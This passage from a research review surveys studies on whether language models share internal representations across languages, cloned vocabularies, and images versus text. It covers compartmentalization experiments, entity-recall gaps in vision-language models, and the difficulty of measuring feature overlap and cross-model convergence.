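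A model with 27 billion parameters has a hundred times as much room as one with 270 million, so it can more easily store several copies of the same fact. If the argument is right, merging should weaken as models grow, unless the training data grows just as fast. But the overlap in finished models mostly rises with size or levels off.

Perhaps models of any size could save capacity by sharing representations across languages, but they must first learn that the languages describe the same world, and larger models are better at learning this. This explanation and the capacity argument lead to opposite predictions about tiny models trained on far too much text for their size. These models should merge the most if lack of capacity drives merging, but the least if merging depends on the ability to learn that connection.

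### The same English text in up to eight vocabularies

Howe and Wingate (2026), in *Language models struggle with compartmentalization*, came close to running this test. To make presentations that differ only in form, they used only English web text and encoded it with up to eight vocabularies. Their tokenizer has 16,384 tokens, each with its own number. In the second vocabulary every number is higher by 16,384, so if "apple" is token 500 in the first, it is token 16,884 in the second. Each vocabulary encodes an equal share of the text, and the model gets no indication that the two numbers stand for the same word. Schäfer, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Language Imbalance in Cross-lingual Generalisation*, used an equivalent construction, which they call cloned languages.

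Howe and Wingate use "compartmentalization" to mean learning the same content separately for each form in which it appears. They measured how much this harms a model by comparing a model that has *c* vocabularies with an otherwise identical model that has one. A model that merged its vocabularies completely would perform almost as well as the one-vocabulary model. They trained models of six sizes, from 1.1 million to about one billion parameters, on about 131 billion tokens each. This is between 6 and 5,000 times the number of tokens usually recommended for models of these sizes, so the smallest models had very little capacity for that much data.

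Using multiple vocabularies slowed learning in models of every size, and the slowdown grew with *c*. With eight vocabularies, a model with 42 million parameters needed five times as many training steps as its single-vocabulary counterpart to reach the same error. Each vocabulary supplies only an eighth of the text, so learning each one independently could have taken eight times as many steps. The model may therefore have shared a little of what it learned across vocabularies.

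The models with several vocabularies also stopped improving at a higher error. At 14.7 million parameters, loss (the standard measure of prediction error, here in natural-log units) was higher by 0.15 with two vocabularies and by about 0.4 with eight. An extra 0.4 means the model typically gives the correct next token about a third less probability. At one billion parameters, the increase was about the same, at 0.15 with two vocabularies and 0.35 to 0.44 with eight.

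Neither explanation predicts this result. The smallest models had the least capacity but still did not merge the presentations, so limited capacity is not enough to cause merging. The largest model was far more capable and did no better at merging them.

Training on several vocabularies does not have to make a model worse. Each token starts training with a random list of numbers, its embedding. When Howe and Wingate gave "apple" the same starting embedding in every vocabulary and let the copies change independently, the model learned as fast as one with a single vocabulary. They also took a finished single-vocabulary model, duplicated its embeddings and trained it for another 2% of the original steps. It then handled up to eight vocabularies with no extra loss. So a merged solution exists, and a model that starts near it stays there, but training from separate random embeddings did not find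 it.

They also checked that the extra loss comes from competition for the model's capacity by changing what the second vocabulary contained. Random tokens did not harm the model's English, but Russian text and a second copy of English both did. The model seems to use its capacity for any data that has structure to learn.

### What it took to make the models merge

To try to reduce the extra loss, Howe and Wingate trained models on translations. Each translation example contained the same passage in two vocabularies, with a marker before each half. The models quickly learned to predict the second half almost perfectly, but for most numbers of vocabularies, the extra loss did not fall. It dropped sharply only with eight vocabularies, and in the billion-parameter model only when at least half of the training data consisted of such pairs. The extra loss then fell to about 0.2. With two vocabularies,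 more translation data made the large model slightly worse.

A model can probably learn to translate without merging because translation here only requires replacing each token with its counterpart. The model can do that with a lookup table that it uses only when it sees the marker. This would be almost exactly picture (c), parallel representations linked by translation.

A stronger remedy is to add a training objective that rewards the model for producing similar middle-layer activations when the same text is written in different vocabularies. The table shows the results for the 14.7-million-parameter model, with the last two losses calculated from the percentages.

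| Vocabularies | Extra loss | Share removed by the alignment objective |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.15 | none |
| 4 | 0.31 | 26% |
| 6 | about 0.37 | 83% |
| 8 | about 0.42 | 84% |

The zero result for two vocabularies depends partly on the settings. The objective removed roughly 43% of the extra loss when the model had to tell each passage apart from 512 others instead of about 30.

Weight decay, a common setting that pulls parameters towards zero during training, had almost no effect by itself. When translation pairs made up three quarters of the data, strong weight decay meant the model needed only six vocabularies to benefit, instead of eight, but it still had no effect with five.

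All these remedies work better when there are more presentations to merge. This follows from the capacity argument, since eight copies waste more room than two. But the argument doesn't explain why the threshold for translation data, with eight vocabularies, was between a quarter and a half of the training data at both 14.7 million and one billion parameters. Howe and Wingate have no definite explanation for the pattern either.

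The paper acknowledges that its models are small, that nearly all its results come from single training runs, and that compartmentalization might disappear at larger scale. It makes no claim about larger multilingual models. Its training setup is also unusual, with passages of only 64 tokens and a very low, constant learning rate, so models trained with other settings might reach the merged solution more easily.

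### What real languages have in common

Cloned languages are easier to merge than real ones in one respect, because their grammar and word frequencies match exactly, but harder in another, because they have no tokens in common. Most real languages share some tokens. English and Finnish texts both contain "London", "2012", punctuation marks, brand names and web addresses. These tokens appear among English words in one language and Finnish words in the other, which favors similar representations of the surrounding words. Even Chinese text contains digits and some names in Latin letters.

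Howe and Wingate also tested real languages, training models of 87 to 620 million parameters on Wikipedia text in English and Chinese. They compared an ordinary shared tokenizer with two completely separate vocabularies. The shared tokenizer gave only slightly better predictions, and a model trained only on English did better than either. Howe and Wingate conclude that small models learn the two languages almost separately at first. However, English and Chinese share so few tokens that the two set-ups hardly differ, so we would expect similar results even if the models shared a good deal between the languages. Training was also short, at 767 million tokens per language, which left the larger models especially undertrained.

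Shared tokens do not guarantee merging. In another experiment, Howe and Wingate taught a 35-million-parameter model facts about 15,000 invented people, both as short biographies and as questions with answers. A model that saw only the biographies recalled 83.8% of the facts in that format. Adding the questions in a separate vocabulary reduced this to 51.5%, and adding them in the same vocabulary reduced it to 18.8%, though the model answered nearly all the questions correctly in both cases. The two formats used the same language, names and facts, but they competed for the model's capacity instead of merging, and sharing tokens made the competition worse.

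In *Beyond the Rosetta Stone*, Blum, Filippova and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation of when shared names are not enough to merge presentations. They trained models with about two million parameters on facts about where and when people were born and died. The facts came in two invented languages, each a set of sentence templates, with names, cities and years spelled the same in both. All the models could recall a fact in the language they had learned it in, but their accuracy in the other language ranged from 40% to 100%.

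The models kept the languages apart when the language was both *informative* and *extractable*. Language is informative if it helps the model predict the answer. For example, French texts mention Paris as a birthplace more often than English texts do, so a model that hasn't yet learned where anyone was born can reduce its errors by predicting Paris in French and London in English. Language is extractable if the model can easily identify it from the text. When both are true, the model learns to distinguish the languages before it learns the facts, and then learns the facts separately for each language. Traces of the early distinction remain even after the model has learned the facts.

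Blum and colleagues tested each condition by changing the data. To make the language less informative, they added new facts so that every city and year appeared equally often in both languages. For comparison, they added the same number of facts in a way that exaggerated the differences between the languages. Models transferred more facts between the balanced languages, even though no more facts appeared in both languages. To change extractability, they used a tokenizer that splits text into single letters and wrote one language entirely in capitals. Transfer was worse than when both languages were in lower case.

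This would explain why script matters so much in the experiments on editing, unlearning and recall. A single Cyrillic letter rules out English, while a model may need several words to distinguish Spanish from Italian. Blum and colleagues also studied four open models of 3 to 7 billion parameters and found that the more tokens a language shared with English, the more consistent its facts were with the English ones, with an average correlation of 0.69. This is weaker evidence than the experiments, because languages that share many tokens with English often resemble it in other ways. But the experiments are also limited, because sets of templates lack most of what makes real languages differ.

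### Sharing without translations or a dominant language

Leino and Tiedemann tested whether real languages merge only when the training data includes translations. They trained four models with 1.4 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens, mostly English with about a fifth Finnish. Translated sentence pairs made up 0%, 1%, 2% or 5% of the data. All four models, including the one trained without pairs, had a similar degree of sharing between the two languages in their middle layers.

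Their canonical correlation scores can't rule out two rotated copies, but another of their tests comes closer. While each model continued an English story, they added a constant set of numbers to its activations to switch the output from English to Finnish. All four models wrote almost perfect Finnish. A language model scored the continuations 2.2 to 2.5 out of 4 for fitting the story, compared with about 2.9 to 3.0 when the story itself was in Finnish. Some of the content therefore survived the change of language. That would be surprising if English and Finnish had unrelated directions, because adding a constant can't rotate one set of directions into the other.

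These results are compatible with Howe and Wingate's, despite seeming to contradict them. English and Finnish share an alphabet and many names, and the web text may also contain translations that the researchers didn't know about, so the models had little to gain from added translations. Leino and Tiedemann also used at most 5% translations, far below the half that the cloned languages needed. Sharing between English and Finnish was already visible after 5,000 steps, but by then the models had trained on about 10 billion tokens, several times as much text as Howe and Wingate collected for English and Chinese. Translations did seem to speed up sharing during roughly the first fifth of training.

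The disagreement with Blum and colleagues is harder to dismiss. In their small models, transfer rose strongly with the proportion of facts that appeared in both languages. One possible reason is that they put the two versions in separate training examples. Stating a fact in both languages makes the language less useful for predicting the answer, while placing a sentence next to its translation mainly teaches the model to translate. Ordinary web text also states many well-known facts in both English and Finnish already. None of these studies tests this explanation in a large model.

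Another possible cause of sharing is a dominant language that the others borrow from. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* tests this with 12-layer models of about 178 million parameters, trained on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. The share of English ranged from 90% down to 20%, and one further model saw no English at all. For each feature, the researchers calculated how evenly its activity was spread over the languages:

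H = −Σ *p* log *p*

Here *p* is one language's share of the text passages that activate the feature, and the sum runs over all five languages. After rescaling, a feature that fires in only one language scores 0 and one that fires equally in all five scores 1. In every mixture, the scores were low in the first layers, high in the middle and lower again towards the end. The model without English had the same pattern, so English was not necessary for sharing.

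English still had an influence. The features that mark other languages overlapped more with those for English as its share of the data grew, from 77% to 84%. The score is also limited because it would rate a feature for full stops as just as multilingual as a feature for London.

A smaller model with four layers had similar scores in every layer, and the researchers take this as a sign that the pattern appears only in models above a certain size. But this model was also shallower and was trained on simple children's stories, so size may not be the reason. Similar scores across layers also don't mean that the model shared nothing. Blum and colleagues trained six-layer models that were much smaller than this one, and some of them merged their two languages completely enough to transfer every fact.

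### Merging continues after accuracy stops rising

Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, followed features through the training of a BLOOM model with about a billion parameters. They used a crosscoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but learns a single dictionary of features for several saved versions of a model. They used it to estimate how much each feature contributed to correct verb agreement after 6, 55 and 341 billion tokens of training.

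After 6 billion tokens of training, many of the important features worked in only one language, such as one that detected the main verb in English sentences. Several features that worked across languages detected punctuation. A few were more abstract, such as a "boss" feature that responded to "chief", the Spanish *jefe*, the Portuguese *chefe* and a Hindi equivalent. Later in training, the model relied more on features that several languages shared.

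For each language, the researchers took the ten features that mattered most for grammatical agreement in number, then counted how many each pair of languages shared. Among English, French, Spanish and Portuguese, this overlap fell slightly between 6 and 55 billion training tokens but was much higher by 341 billion. The model's accuracy on the agreement test had already levelled off by 55 billion tokens, so it kept merging features without getting better at the test, although its general predictions may still have been improving.

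Hindi and Arabic overlapped much less with the others, and most of the features Hindi shared were for punctuation and brackets. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the high scores for shared features in models trained on Arabic and Chinese. Hindi verbs can agree with the object as well as the subject, so a model needs some different features to handle them. Low overlap on verb agreement is therefore weak evidence that the model would also represent London separately in each language. The lists also have only ten entries each, and the study shows shared features becoming more important, not two particular features merging.

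Leino and Tiedemann found a seemingly opposite trend. After an early fall, the number of neurons that indicate the language rose in all their models until the end of training. Both trends can occur in the same model, since these language-specific neurons were mostly in the first and last layers, while Bayazit and colleagues studied a middle layer. A model can improve its shared representation of content and its separate treatment of English and Finnish word forms at the same time, as picture (b), a shared core plus retained information, would predict.

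### Two models that never met

Similar representations can also arise without any pressure to save space. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* examines models that each learned only one language and share no parameters, and looks for a rotation that would turn one model's activations into another's. Averaged over 36 language pairs, a sentence was closest to its translation in 0.2% of cases without a rotation and in 88.7% with the best rotation for each pair.

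The rotation also preserved factual information. In one test, the English model read a prompt about the capital of one country, and the German model read a German prompt about the capital of another. The researchers replaced the German model's activation at the country's name with the rotated English one. This raised the probability that the German model would answer with the capital of the English prompt's country in 85% of cases, compared with 98% when the replacement came from the German model itself. Across five target languages, including Chinese and Japanese, the success rate was 66% to 85%. Any increase in probability counted as a success, so random changes succeeded about half the time. Unrotated activations succeeded less often than random changes.

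Two separately trained models can therefore learn nearly the same relationships among entities, even though neither can use the other's activations. This similarity must come from the languages and what people write about, since the models never had to share parameters. A single model could likewise learn two copies with closely matching structure. Joint training must also align those copies, and this step fails with cloned vocabularies.

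### More room or more sharing

Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, provide the broadest evidence on how model size affects learning in several languages at once, from 774 training runs with models of up to 8 billion parameters. They compared a model trained on one language with a model trained half on that language and half on another, and counted how much text each needed to reach the same loss:

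transfer score = (2 × tokens for the single-language model − tokens for the bilingual model) / tokens for the single-language model

If the single-language model needs 42 billion tokens and the bilingual one needs 84 billion, the score is 0, because the bilingual model was trained on the same amount of the target language and the other language didn't help. If the bilingual model needs 63 billion, the score is 0.5. A negative score means that the second language hindered learning of the target language. At 2 billion parameters, the average was −0.23 for languages with the same script and −0.39 for those with different scripts, though most of these scores are estimates from a test that takes less compute.

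As models grew, scores rose modestly for language pairs that already helped each other, such as Spanish and Portuguese, and rose toward zero for pairs that interfered with each other, such as English and Chinese.

The improvement for English and Chinese could come from extra capacity alone, without any merging. A model with ample room that learned the two languages completely separately would score exactly zero, so a rise towards zero shows that the languages compete less. Only a score above zero shows that learning one language helps with another, so the gains for related languages are better evidence that larger models share more. But what those languages share may be grammar and spelling rather than knowledge of particular entities.

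Longpre and colleagues also estimated how much the model and its training text must grow to add languages without making predictions worse. Quadrupling the number of languages requires a model about 1.4 times as large and 2.74 times as much text in total. Learning the languages together therefore reduces the text needed for each one by 32%. If the languages were fully merged, however, the model should hardly need to grow.

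## Pictures and names: whether image and text lead to the same representation

Pictures are a harder test of shared representations than a second language, but some early findings were encouraging. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, 2021) examined CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with captions, and described a neuron that responded to both pictures of Spider-Man and the word "spider". In 2024, Anthropic found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in photographs and in text in several languages. These isolated examples show that images and text can share a representation, but not how common this is or whether a model can use a picture of the bridge to recall facts it learned from text.

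### How a picture enters the model

CLIP and its successors have one encoder for images and another for text. Each encoder turns its input into a single list of numbers, called an embedding. Training pulls the embeddings of an image and its caption together and pushes those of mismatched pairs apart. These models can pick the caption that fits a picture, but they can't write an answer to a question.

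Models that answer questions about pictures are usually language models with a vision encoder attached. In LLaVA, a widely studied open family, the encoder (often CLIP's) computes a list of numbers for each patch of the picture. A small adapter converts these lists into the format of the language model's token embeddings, and the language model processes them in one sequence with the question's tokens. PaliGemma-3B, a Google model of this type, turns a 448-by-448-pixel picture into 1,024 image tokens. Other models receive the encoder's output through extra attention layers (cross-attention). Native models, such as Gemma 3, learn from images and text together from the beginning.

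In a model with an adapter, a name and a picture start out very differently. *Process then Retrieve* (Shanbhag, Mandala et al., 2026) examined the nearest neighbours of words and image patches before the first layer of PaliGemma's language model. The nearest neighbours of a word such as "car" were mostly variants of its spelling, because later layers had not yet added its meaning. The nearest neighbours of an image patch already showed related content, because the vision encoder had processed the image. The language model therefore receives image tokens that are partly interpreted, but in a form that was absent from its text training.

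### The same question with a name and with a picture

A simple test is to ask a factual question twice, once with the entity's name and once with its picture. A model that fails with the picture may simply not have recognised the entity, so researchers also ask it to name what the picture shows, and keep only the entities it names correctly. If it still answers less accurately with pictures than with names, it can get from the picture to the name and from the name to the fact, but not reliably from the picture to the fact.

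Cohen, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Performance Gap in Entity Knowledge Extraction Across Modalities in Vision Language Models*, built a test of this kind from 15,395 pictures of celebrities, landmarks, paintings and brand logos. The same model answers two versions of each question. For example, one version asks for the spouse of Robin Williams, and the other shows his picture and asks for the spouse of the subject of the image.

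| Model | Entities it could name | Accuracy from name | Accuracy from picture | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 925 | 45.3% | 27.6% | 39% |
| LLaVA-MORE-8B (with CLIP) | 844 | 37.8% | 21.6% | 43% |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 1,286 | 65.6% | 53.4% | 19% |
| Qwen2-VL | 3,143 | 47.6% | 43.3% | 9% |

When asked for a spouse or parent, the models often named the person in the picture instead, as if they had recognised the person but got no further. Occasionally the picture helped, for example when a French national team shirt indicated an athlete's native language. The 34-billion-parameter LLaVA lost a smaller share of its accuracy than the 7-billion one, but it is also a newer version, and each model answered questions about a different set of entities.

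Ashok, Chaubey and colleagues (2025), in *Can VLMs Recall Factual Associations From Visual References?*, found a much larger gap. They tested seven models from the InstructBLIP, LLaVA and GPT-4V families on pictures of everyday objects, dishes, landmarks and handwritten digits. They kept a question only if the model named the thing in the picture, answered correctly when given both the picture and the name, and could not answer from a meaningless image such as random pixels. On these questions, the models were right 84.70% of the time with only the name and 42.05% with only the picture.

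This filter favours names. It kept only questions that the model had answered correctly when given the name, including some it answered by luck, and no similar step selected questions that it could answer from the picture alone. Accuracy with both picture and name is 100% by construction. It fell by about 15 points without the picture and by about 58 without the name. The 15-point drop roughly indicates how much the answers vary when any part of the input changes, so luck probably explains only a small part of the 58-point drop.

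The result was most extreme for digits. The models scored 98.66% on sums such as "5 + 17" but 31.28% when the 5 appeared only in the picture, even though they had correctly named the digit. Adding 17 to 5 doesn't require recalling a stored fact about 5, so the models' difficulty in using what they recognise isn't limited to remembering facts.

### Architecture, training and size

In *Too Late to Recall*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models, each on 1,000 questions about entities it had correctly identified in pictures. They compared each model's answers with those of the text-only language model it was built from, which was given the entity's name instead of the picture. Natively multimodal models have no separate text-only version, so presumably the same model answered from both the picture and the name. Eleven of the 14 models did worse with pictures than with names.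 The table shows the four model families tested at two sizes.

| Family | Type | Size | From name | From picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | adapter | 7B | 30% | 19% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | adapter | 13B | 44% | 28% |
| Pixtral | adapter | 12B | 41% | 36% |
| Pixtral | adapter | 124B | 68% | 56% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | adapter | 7B | 30% | 28% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | adapter | 72B | 49% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 | native | 12B | 40% | 40% |
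| Gemma 3 | native | 27B | 46% | 46% |

LLaVA-MORE-8B did worst, falling from 41% to 23%. Llama 3.2 Vision, the only model with cross-attention, fell from 36% to 31%. Three large native models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick) each lost three or four points. With 1,000 questions, chance could produce differences of that size, so the evidence for a gap is strong only for LLaVA, Pixtral and perhaps Llama 3.2 Vision.

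Developers often retrain the language model when they attach the vision encoder, and it could forget facts in the process, which would lower its score in this comparison for reasons unrelated to pictures. Cohen and colleagues avoided this by testing the same model with both images and text, and the two studies found similar losses for the models they both tested. LLaVA-1.5-7B lost 39% of its accuracy in one study and 37% in the other, and LLaVA-MORE lost 43% and 44%. Forgetting is therefore unlikely to be the main cause.

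Model size had no consistent effect. Both LLaVA-1.5 models lost a little over a third of their accuracy. The larger Pixtral lost 18%, while the smaller one, a tenth of its size, lost 12%. Gemma 3 had no gap at either size. How developers combined images and text seems to matter more. Venhoff and colleagues suggest that Qwen2.5-VL does well despite its adapter because its developers trained it on over 4 trillion tokens of multimodal data.

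Newer models still do worse with pictures than with names on some tasks. *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that scores fell by about 8 to 28 points when encyclopedic questions about cultural concepts referred to a picture instead of naming the concept. The largest drop was for GPT-5.2, one of the strongest models tested. Some of the decline may come from failures to recognise the picture, because a model's ability to describe a concept in words did not reliably predict whether it could identify that concept in an image.

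Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, separate these causes in four open models, including Qwen3-VL-8B. If a model recognises the entity but answers wrongly, they repeat the question with the entity's name in it. If the model then answers correctly, they count the fact as unrecallable from the picture. If it still answers wrongly, they count the fact as unknown. Their recognition check is easier than naming, because the model only has to accept the right name and reject three wrong ones. The model may therefore pass the check for some entities it could not have named, and adding the name may improve its answers partly by helping it recognise the entity.

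### Recognition in the wrong layers

Venhoff and colleagues explain the gap by the order of the layers. In a text-only model, multi-layer perceptrons in the early layers respond to the tokens of a name by adding facts about the entity. In LLaVA, the image tokens entering these layers don't resemble any name, so the perceptrons respond little to them. The model identifies what the picture shows only in the middle layers, after the layers that would have added the facts.

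To test this, they added noise to the tokens for the entity's name or image and estimated how much each layer contributed to the resulting change in the answer. In the text-only models, the important layers were the early ones at the name and the middle-to-late ones at the last token of the prompt. In three LLaVA models given pictures, only the later group mattered. Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which do little or no worse with pictures than with names, used both groups for both kinds of input.

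Next, they took questions that a LLaVA model got wrong from the picture and its text-only counterpart got right from the name. They copied the outputs of the text-only model's early perceptron layers into the LLaVA model. This corrected 35% of the answers on average, compared with 16% when they copied the outputs to randomly chosen positions. The result confirms that the LLaVA models lack something these early layers supply. But the copied outputs probably contain the facts themselves, so the result doesn't show that late recognition caused the facts to be missing.

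Cohen and colleagues provide better evidence about timing. While LLaVA-1.5-7B processed a picture of one entity, they replaced the activations of all its image tokens at one layer with those from a picture of another entity. The model named the entity from the other picture if they did this before about layer 20 of 32, and the original entity if they did it later. The entity's identity therefore reached the question's tokens only after more than half of the layers. The switch happened at about layer 17 in one version of LLaVA-MORE and layer 24 in another.

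*Process then Retrieve* concludes that PaliGemma hardly alters its image representations from layer to layer. Shanbhag and colleagues copied the model's image-token activations from layers 2–4 into layers 15–17, and the output barely changed, whereas the same swap for text tokens changed it drastically. But the image swap may have had little effect because PaliGemma had already taken the information it used from the image tokens before layer 15. This happened in LLaVA, where swaps in late layers made little difference even when the activations came from a picture of a different person.

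If late recognition is the problem, having the model write down the name should help, because its early layers can then process the name as text. Venhoff and colleagues tested this by asking the models to reason in writing before answering. Pixtral-124B's accuracy from pictures rose from 56% to 71%, close to the 72% its text-only counterpart reached with the same instruction. Pixtral-12B rose from 36% to 48% and overtook its counterpart. LLaVA-1.5-13B improved from 28% to 37%, but the 7B version did not improve. The text-only models also gained one to seven points, so some of the benefit comes from reasoning in general.

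Pixtral thus seems to reach many facts by first translating the image into a name, as picture (c), parallel representations linked by translation, would predict. Gemma 3 can use the same layers for images and text without generating any text first, which fits a shared core better. *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress* (2026) describes a 2025 study that found separate circuits for recalling facts about entities presented as images and as text. The results for Gemma 3 suggest that this does not hold for every model.

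Recall also seems to work better when the two representations are more alike. Ashok and colleagues ran LLaVA-Vicuna-7B with only the picture, then with both the picture and the name, and compared the last token's activations. In the later layers, these were more similar for questions that the model answered correctly from the picture. A probe on these activations detected failures with over 92% accuracy. In the four newer models, Vo and colleagues found only a weak signal for whether naming the entity would correct a wrong answer. Their task was harder because the probe had to separate facts a model didn't know from facts it knew but couldn't recall from the picture. Ashok and colleagues had already filtered out the unknown facts.

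### Separate directions for one concept

The evidence so far comes mainly from models' answers, but we can also look at their representations directly. In models like CLIP, the most obvious pattern is the modality gap, which means that image and text embeddings occupy separate regions even though training pulls matching pairs together. (Some papers use the same term for the difference in accuracy between pictures and names.) Earlier work summarised by Shanbhag and colleagues found that the gap exists before training, when the parameters are still random, and persists because images contain more detail than their captions.

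Image and text embeddings can occupy separate regions and still represent concepts the same way. For example, every image embedding might contain the same extra component that marks it as an image, while the direction for "baseball" is the same in both modalities. That would be a simple case of picture (b), a shared core plus retained information.

Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Concept, Different Directions*, tested whether the directions are identical in four models of this type (CLIP, MetaCLIP, OpenCLIP and SigLIP2). They trained one sparse autoencoder on image embeddings and another on text embeddings. They then ran captioned images through both and looked for image and text features that tended to be active for the same items, because such pairs probably represent the same concept. They measured the cosine distance (1 minus cosine similarity) between the directions of the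 two features in each pair.

Features that were more often active together tended to have closer directions, but even the best-matched pairs (with correlations of at least 0.8) had clearly different directions in all four models. For "baseball", the correlation was 0.67 and the distance was 0.42, an angle of about 55 degrees. For "policeman", the distance was 0.50, or 60 degrees. Two random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions would be almost perpendicular, so the image and text directions for "baseball" are clearly related, though far from identical.

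Some of the distance may come from the method. Even two dictionaries trained on the same activations don't match exactly, and a feature for baseball scenes may also respond to grass and crowds, which captions rarely mention. Lee and colleagues also prove that a modality gap implies different directions for at least one concept, but the proof assumes that an image and its caption contain exactly the same concepts at the same strengths, so only the directions could differ. The measured distances are therefore better evidence than the proof.

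Pictures and names may be closer together for some concepts than for others. Training rewards similarity between whole embeddings, so common concepts contribute more to the reward and training may align them more strongly. If so, the picture and name of a famous city should be closer together than those of a village.

### How the dictionary can split or merge a concept

These directions make it risky to count shared features across modalities. Suppose that "baseball" has the direction **φ** in images and **ψ** in text, both of length 1, and that their cosine similarity is ρ. An autoencoder trained on both kinds of embedding has to reconstruct both directions. If it has two features to spare, it can assign one to **φ** and one to **ψ** and make no error. With only one feature, the best it can do is to use the direction halfway between them. It then loses the following share of each embedding's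 squared length:

share lost = (1 − ρ) / 2

For "baseball", ρ is 1 − 0.42 = 0.58, so a single feature would lose 21%. Training penalises reconstruction errors, so the autoencoder will use two features whenever it has enough features to do so. The concept then activates one feature for a picture and another for a word, and it counts as unshared in an overlap score.

Lee and colleagues prove a general version of this for very sparse embeddings. *n* concepts can have up to 2*n* directions, one each for image and text. A dictionary with at least 2*n* features gives each direction its own feature, while a smaller one has to combine some of them. Which ones it combines depends mainly on the angles between them, not their meaning. If the image directions for baseball and softball are closer to each other than either is to its text counterpart, a small dictionary may use one image feature for both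 sports and still have separate features for image and text.

The same model can therefore appear to have one concept or two, depending on the size of the dictionary. Some researchers try to avoid splitting by adding a rule that rewards the autoencoder for using the same features for an image and its caption, but this also lets them determine the result. For one such rule, Lee and colleagues calculate that the autoencoder keeps two features as long as the weight of the reward is below

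2(1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ)

and merges them above it. For "baseball", the threshold is 0.53. Crossing it changes the number of features from two to one without any change in the model.

Their alternative is to train the two dictionaries separately and match up the features afterwards. They tested this on CLIP by using the features to find the right caption for an image. The correct caption came first 16.0% of the time, compared with 6.1% for a single shared dictionary and 7.1% for the better of two rules that reward sharing. CLIP's representations of pictures and words therefore do correspond, but training a single dictionary is a poor way to find the matches.

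Lee and colleagues have not tested models like LLaVA, which process image tokens in a language model. In *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, Liao, Yang and Wei (2026) trained a single dictionary on image patches and text tokens in one such model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They added a rule that encouraged features to cover whole regions of a picture instead of scattered patches. The rule applied only to images, yet the proportion of features with consistent meanings in images and text rose by 4.3% at layer 5, as judged by other AI models. The effect is small, but here too the measured agreement between modalities depended on how they trained the dictionary.

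### Whether larger models agree more

The entity tests and the work on feature directions provide little evidence about whether model size has a steady effect. The best-known claim about size is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, that separately trained vision and language models become more alike as they grow.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that larger models can appear more alike by chance. One reason is that their activations contain more numbers. The usual tests use 1,024 captioned images, while an activation can have up to 8,192 numbers. In these tests, measures that compare the whole pattern of similarities, such as centered kernel alignment (CKA), give a positive score even to unrelated activations, and the score grows with the activations' length. The other reason is that researchers usually compare every layer of one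 model with every layer of the other and report the best score. A deeper model has more layers to compare, so its best score will be higher even if the two models' activations are unrelated.

Their remedy, null calibration, resembles the random baseline for feature overlap. They shuffle the captions so that each image has the wrong one, then take the highest score across all pairs of layers. They repeat this many times and use the 95th percentile of these scores as the baseline in the same correction formula. Scores below this baseline count as zero. Because the baseline also uses the highest score from each shuffle, it accounts for the advantage deeper models get from having more pairs of layers to choose from.

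Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models. Before calibration, the CKA score correlated at 0.86 with the language model's ability. Afterwards, the correlation was 0.45, and they found no systematic increase with model size. Agreement about nearest neighbours correlated at about 0.85 both before and after. Chance barely affects that measure, because two random lists of ten neighbours out of 1,023 have only about 1% in common, regardless of model size. They conclude that models converge on which items are close together, but not on the overall arrangement or the exact distances. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

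*Back into Plato's Cave* disputes that this agreement is local. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 items are the closest 1%, and in such a small collection the nearest neighbour of a car may be the only other car. When the researchers enlarged the collection to 15 million items, the agreement between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of models of the same modality still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the enlarged collections. With more cars in the collection, the vision model's nearest neighbour was a car in the same pose, while the language model's was a caption about the same make of car. In a collection of a million items, stronger language models no longer agreed noticeably more with the vision model about the ten nearest neighbours, but they did about the nearest 1%.

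This matters for entities because telling London from Paris requires fine distinctions. Two models that both place London among large European cities would score well on the coarse test, even if their representations differed on everything that sets London apart.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) raises a different objection, that Gröger and colleagues changed two things at once when they compared local with global agreement. The neighbour test depends only on *which* items are close, while CKA also depends on *how* close they are. The paper separates the two with a global test that does not compare the distances themselves. The test links all 1,024 items in each model into a single network with the smallest possible total length, called a minimum spanning tree, and counts the links that two models share. After null calibration,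 this score also rose with model size. Across the 204 pairs, its correlation with the neighbour score was 0.968.

That correlation is partly expected, because a minimum spanning tree always contains the link between each item and its nearest neighbour, and these links make up at least half of the tree. The "global" test is therefore largely another test of neighbours. It also uses the same 1,024 items, so the objection about small collections still applies.

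The more useful result is that larger vision and language models agree more on which items belong together, but it is much less clear that they agree more on how far apart those items are. You and colleagues gave each common link a weight that falls as its lengths in the two models diverge. At a moderate setting, where a 10% difference reduces the weight to 0.39, the models kept 39% of their neighbour agreement and 35% of their agreement on the tree. Some loss is inevitable under a stricter test, but the advantage of larger models also shrank as the test became stricter.

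*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) sensibly concludes that whether two models have the same representation is not a yes-or-no question. It treats each test as a separate criterion and describes what the models have in common by the criteria they pass.

Even if two models passed all of these tests, that would be weaker evidence of a merged concept than sharing inside one model. Two models can arrive at similar groupings just because they learn from material about the same world, as can models that each learned a single language. Inside one model, researchers can test directly whether a picture leads to what the model learned from the name. All 204 pairs of models agreed on neighbours more than expected by chance, including pairs of CLIP and LLaMA models. Yet LLaVA-MORE, which connects CLIP to a later Llama model through an adapter, lost 43% of its accuracy on facts about entities it had correctly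 named from their pictures.

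## Whether shared features mean a single concept

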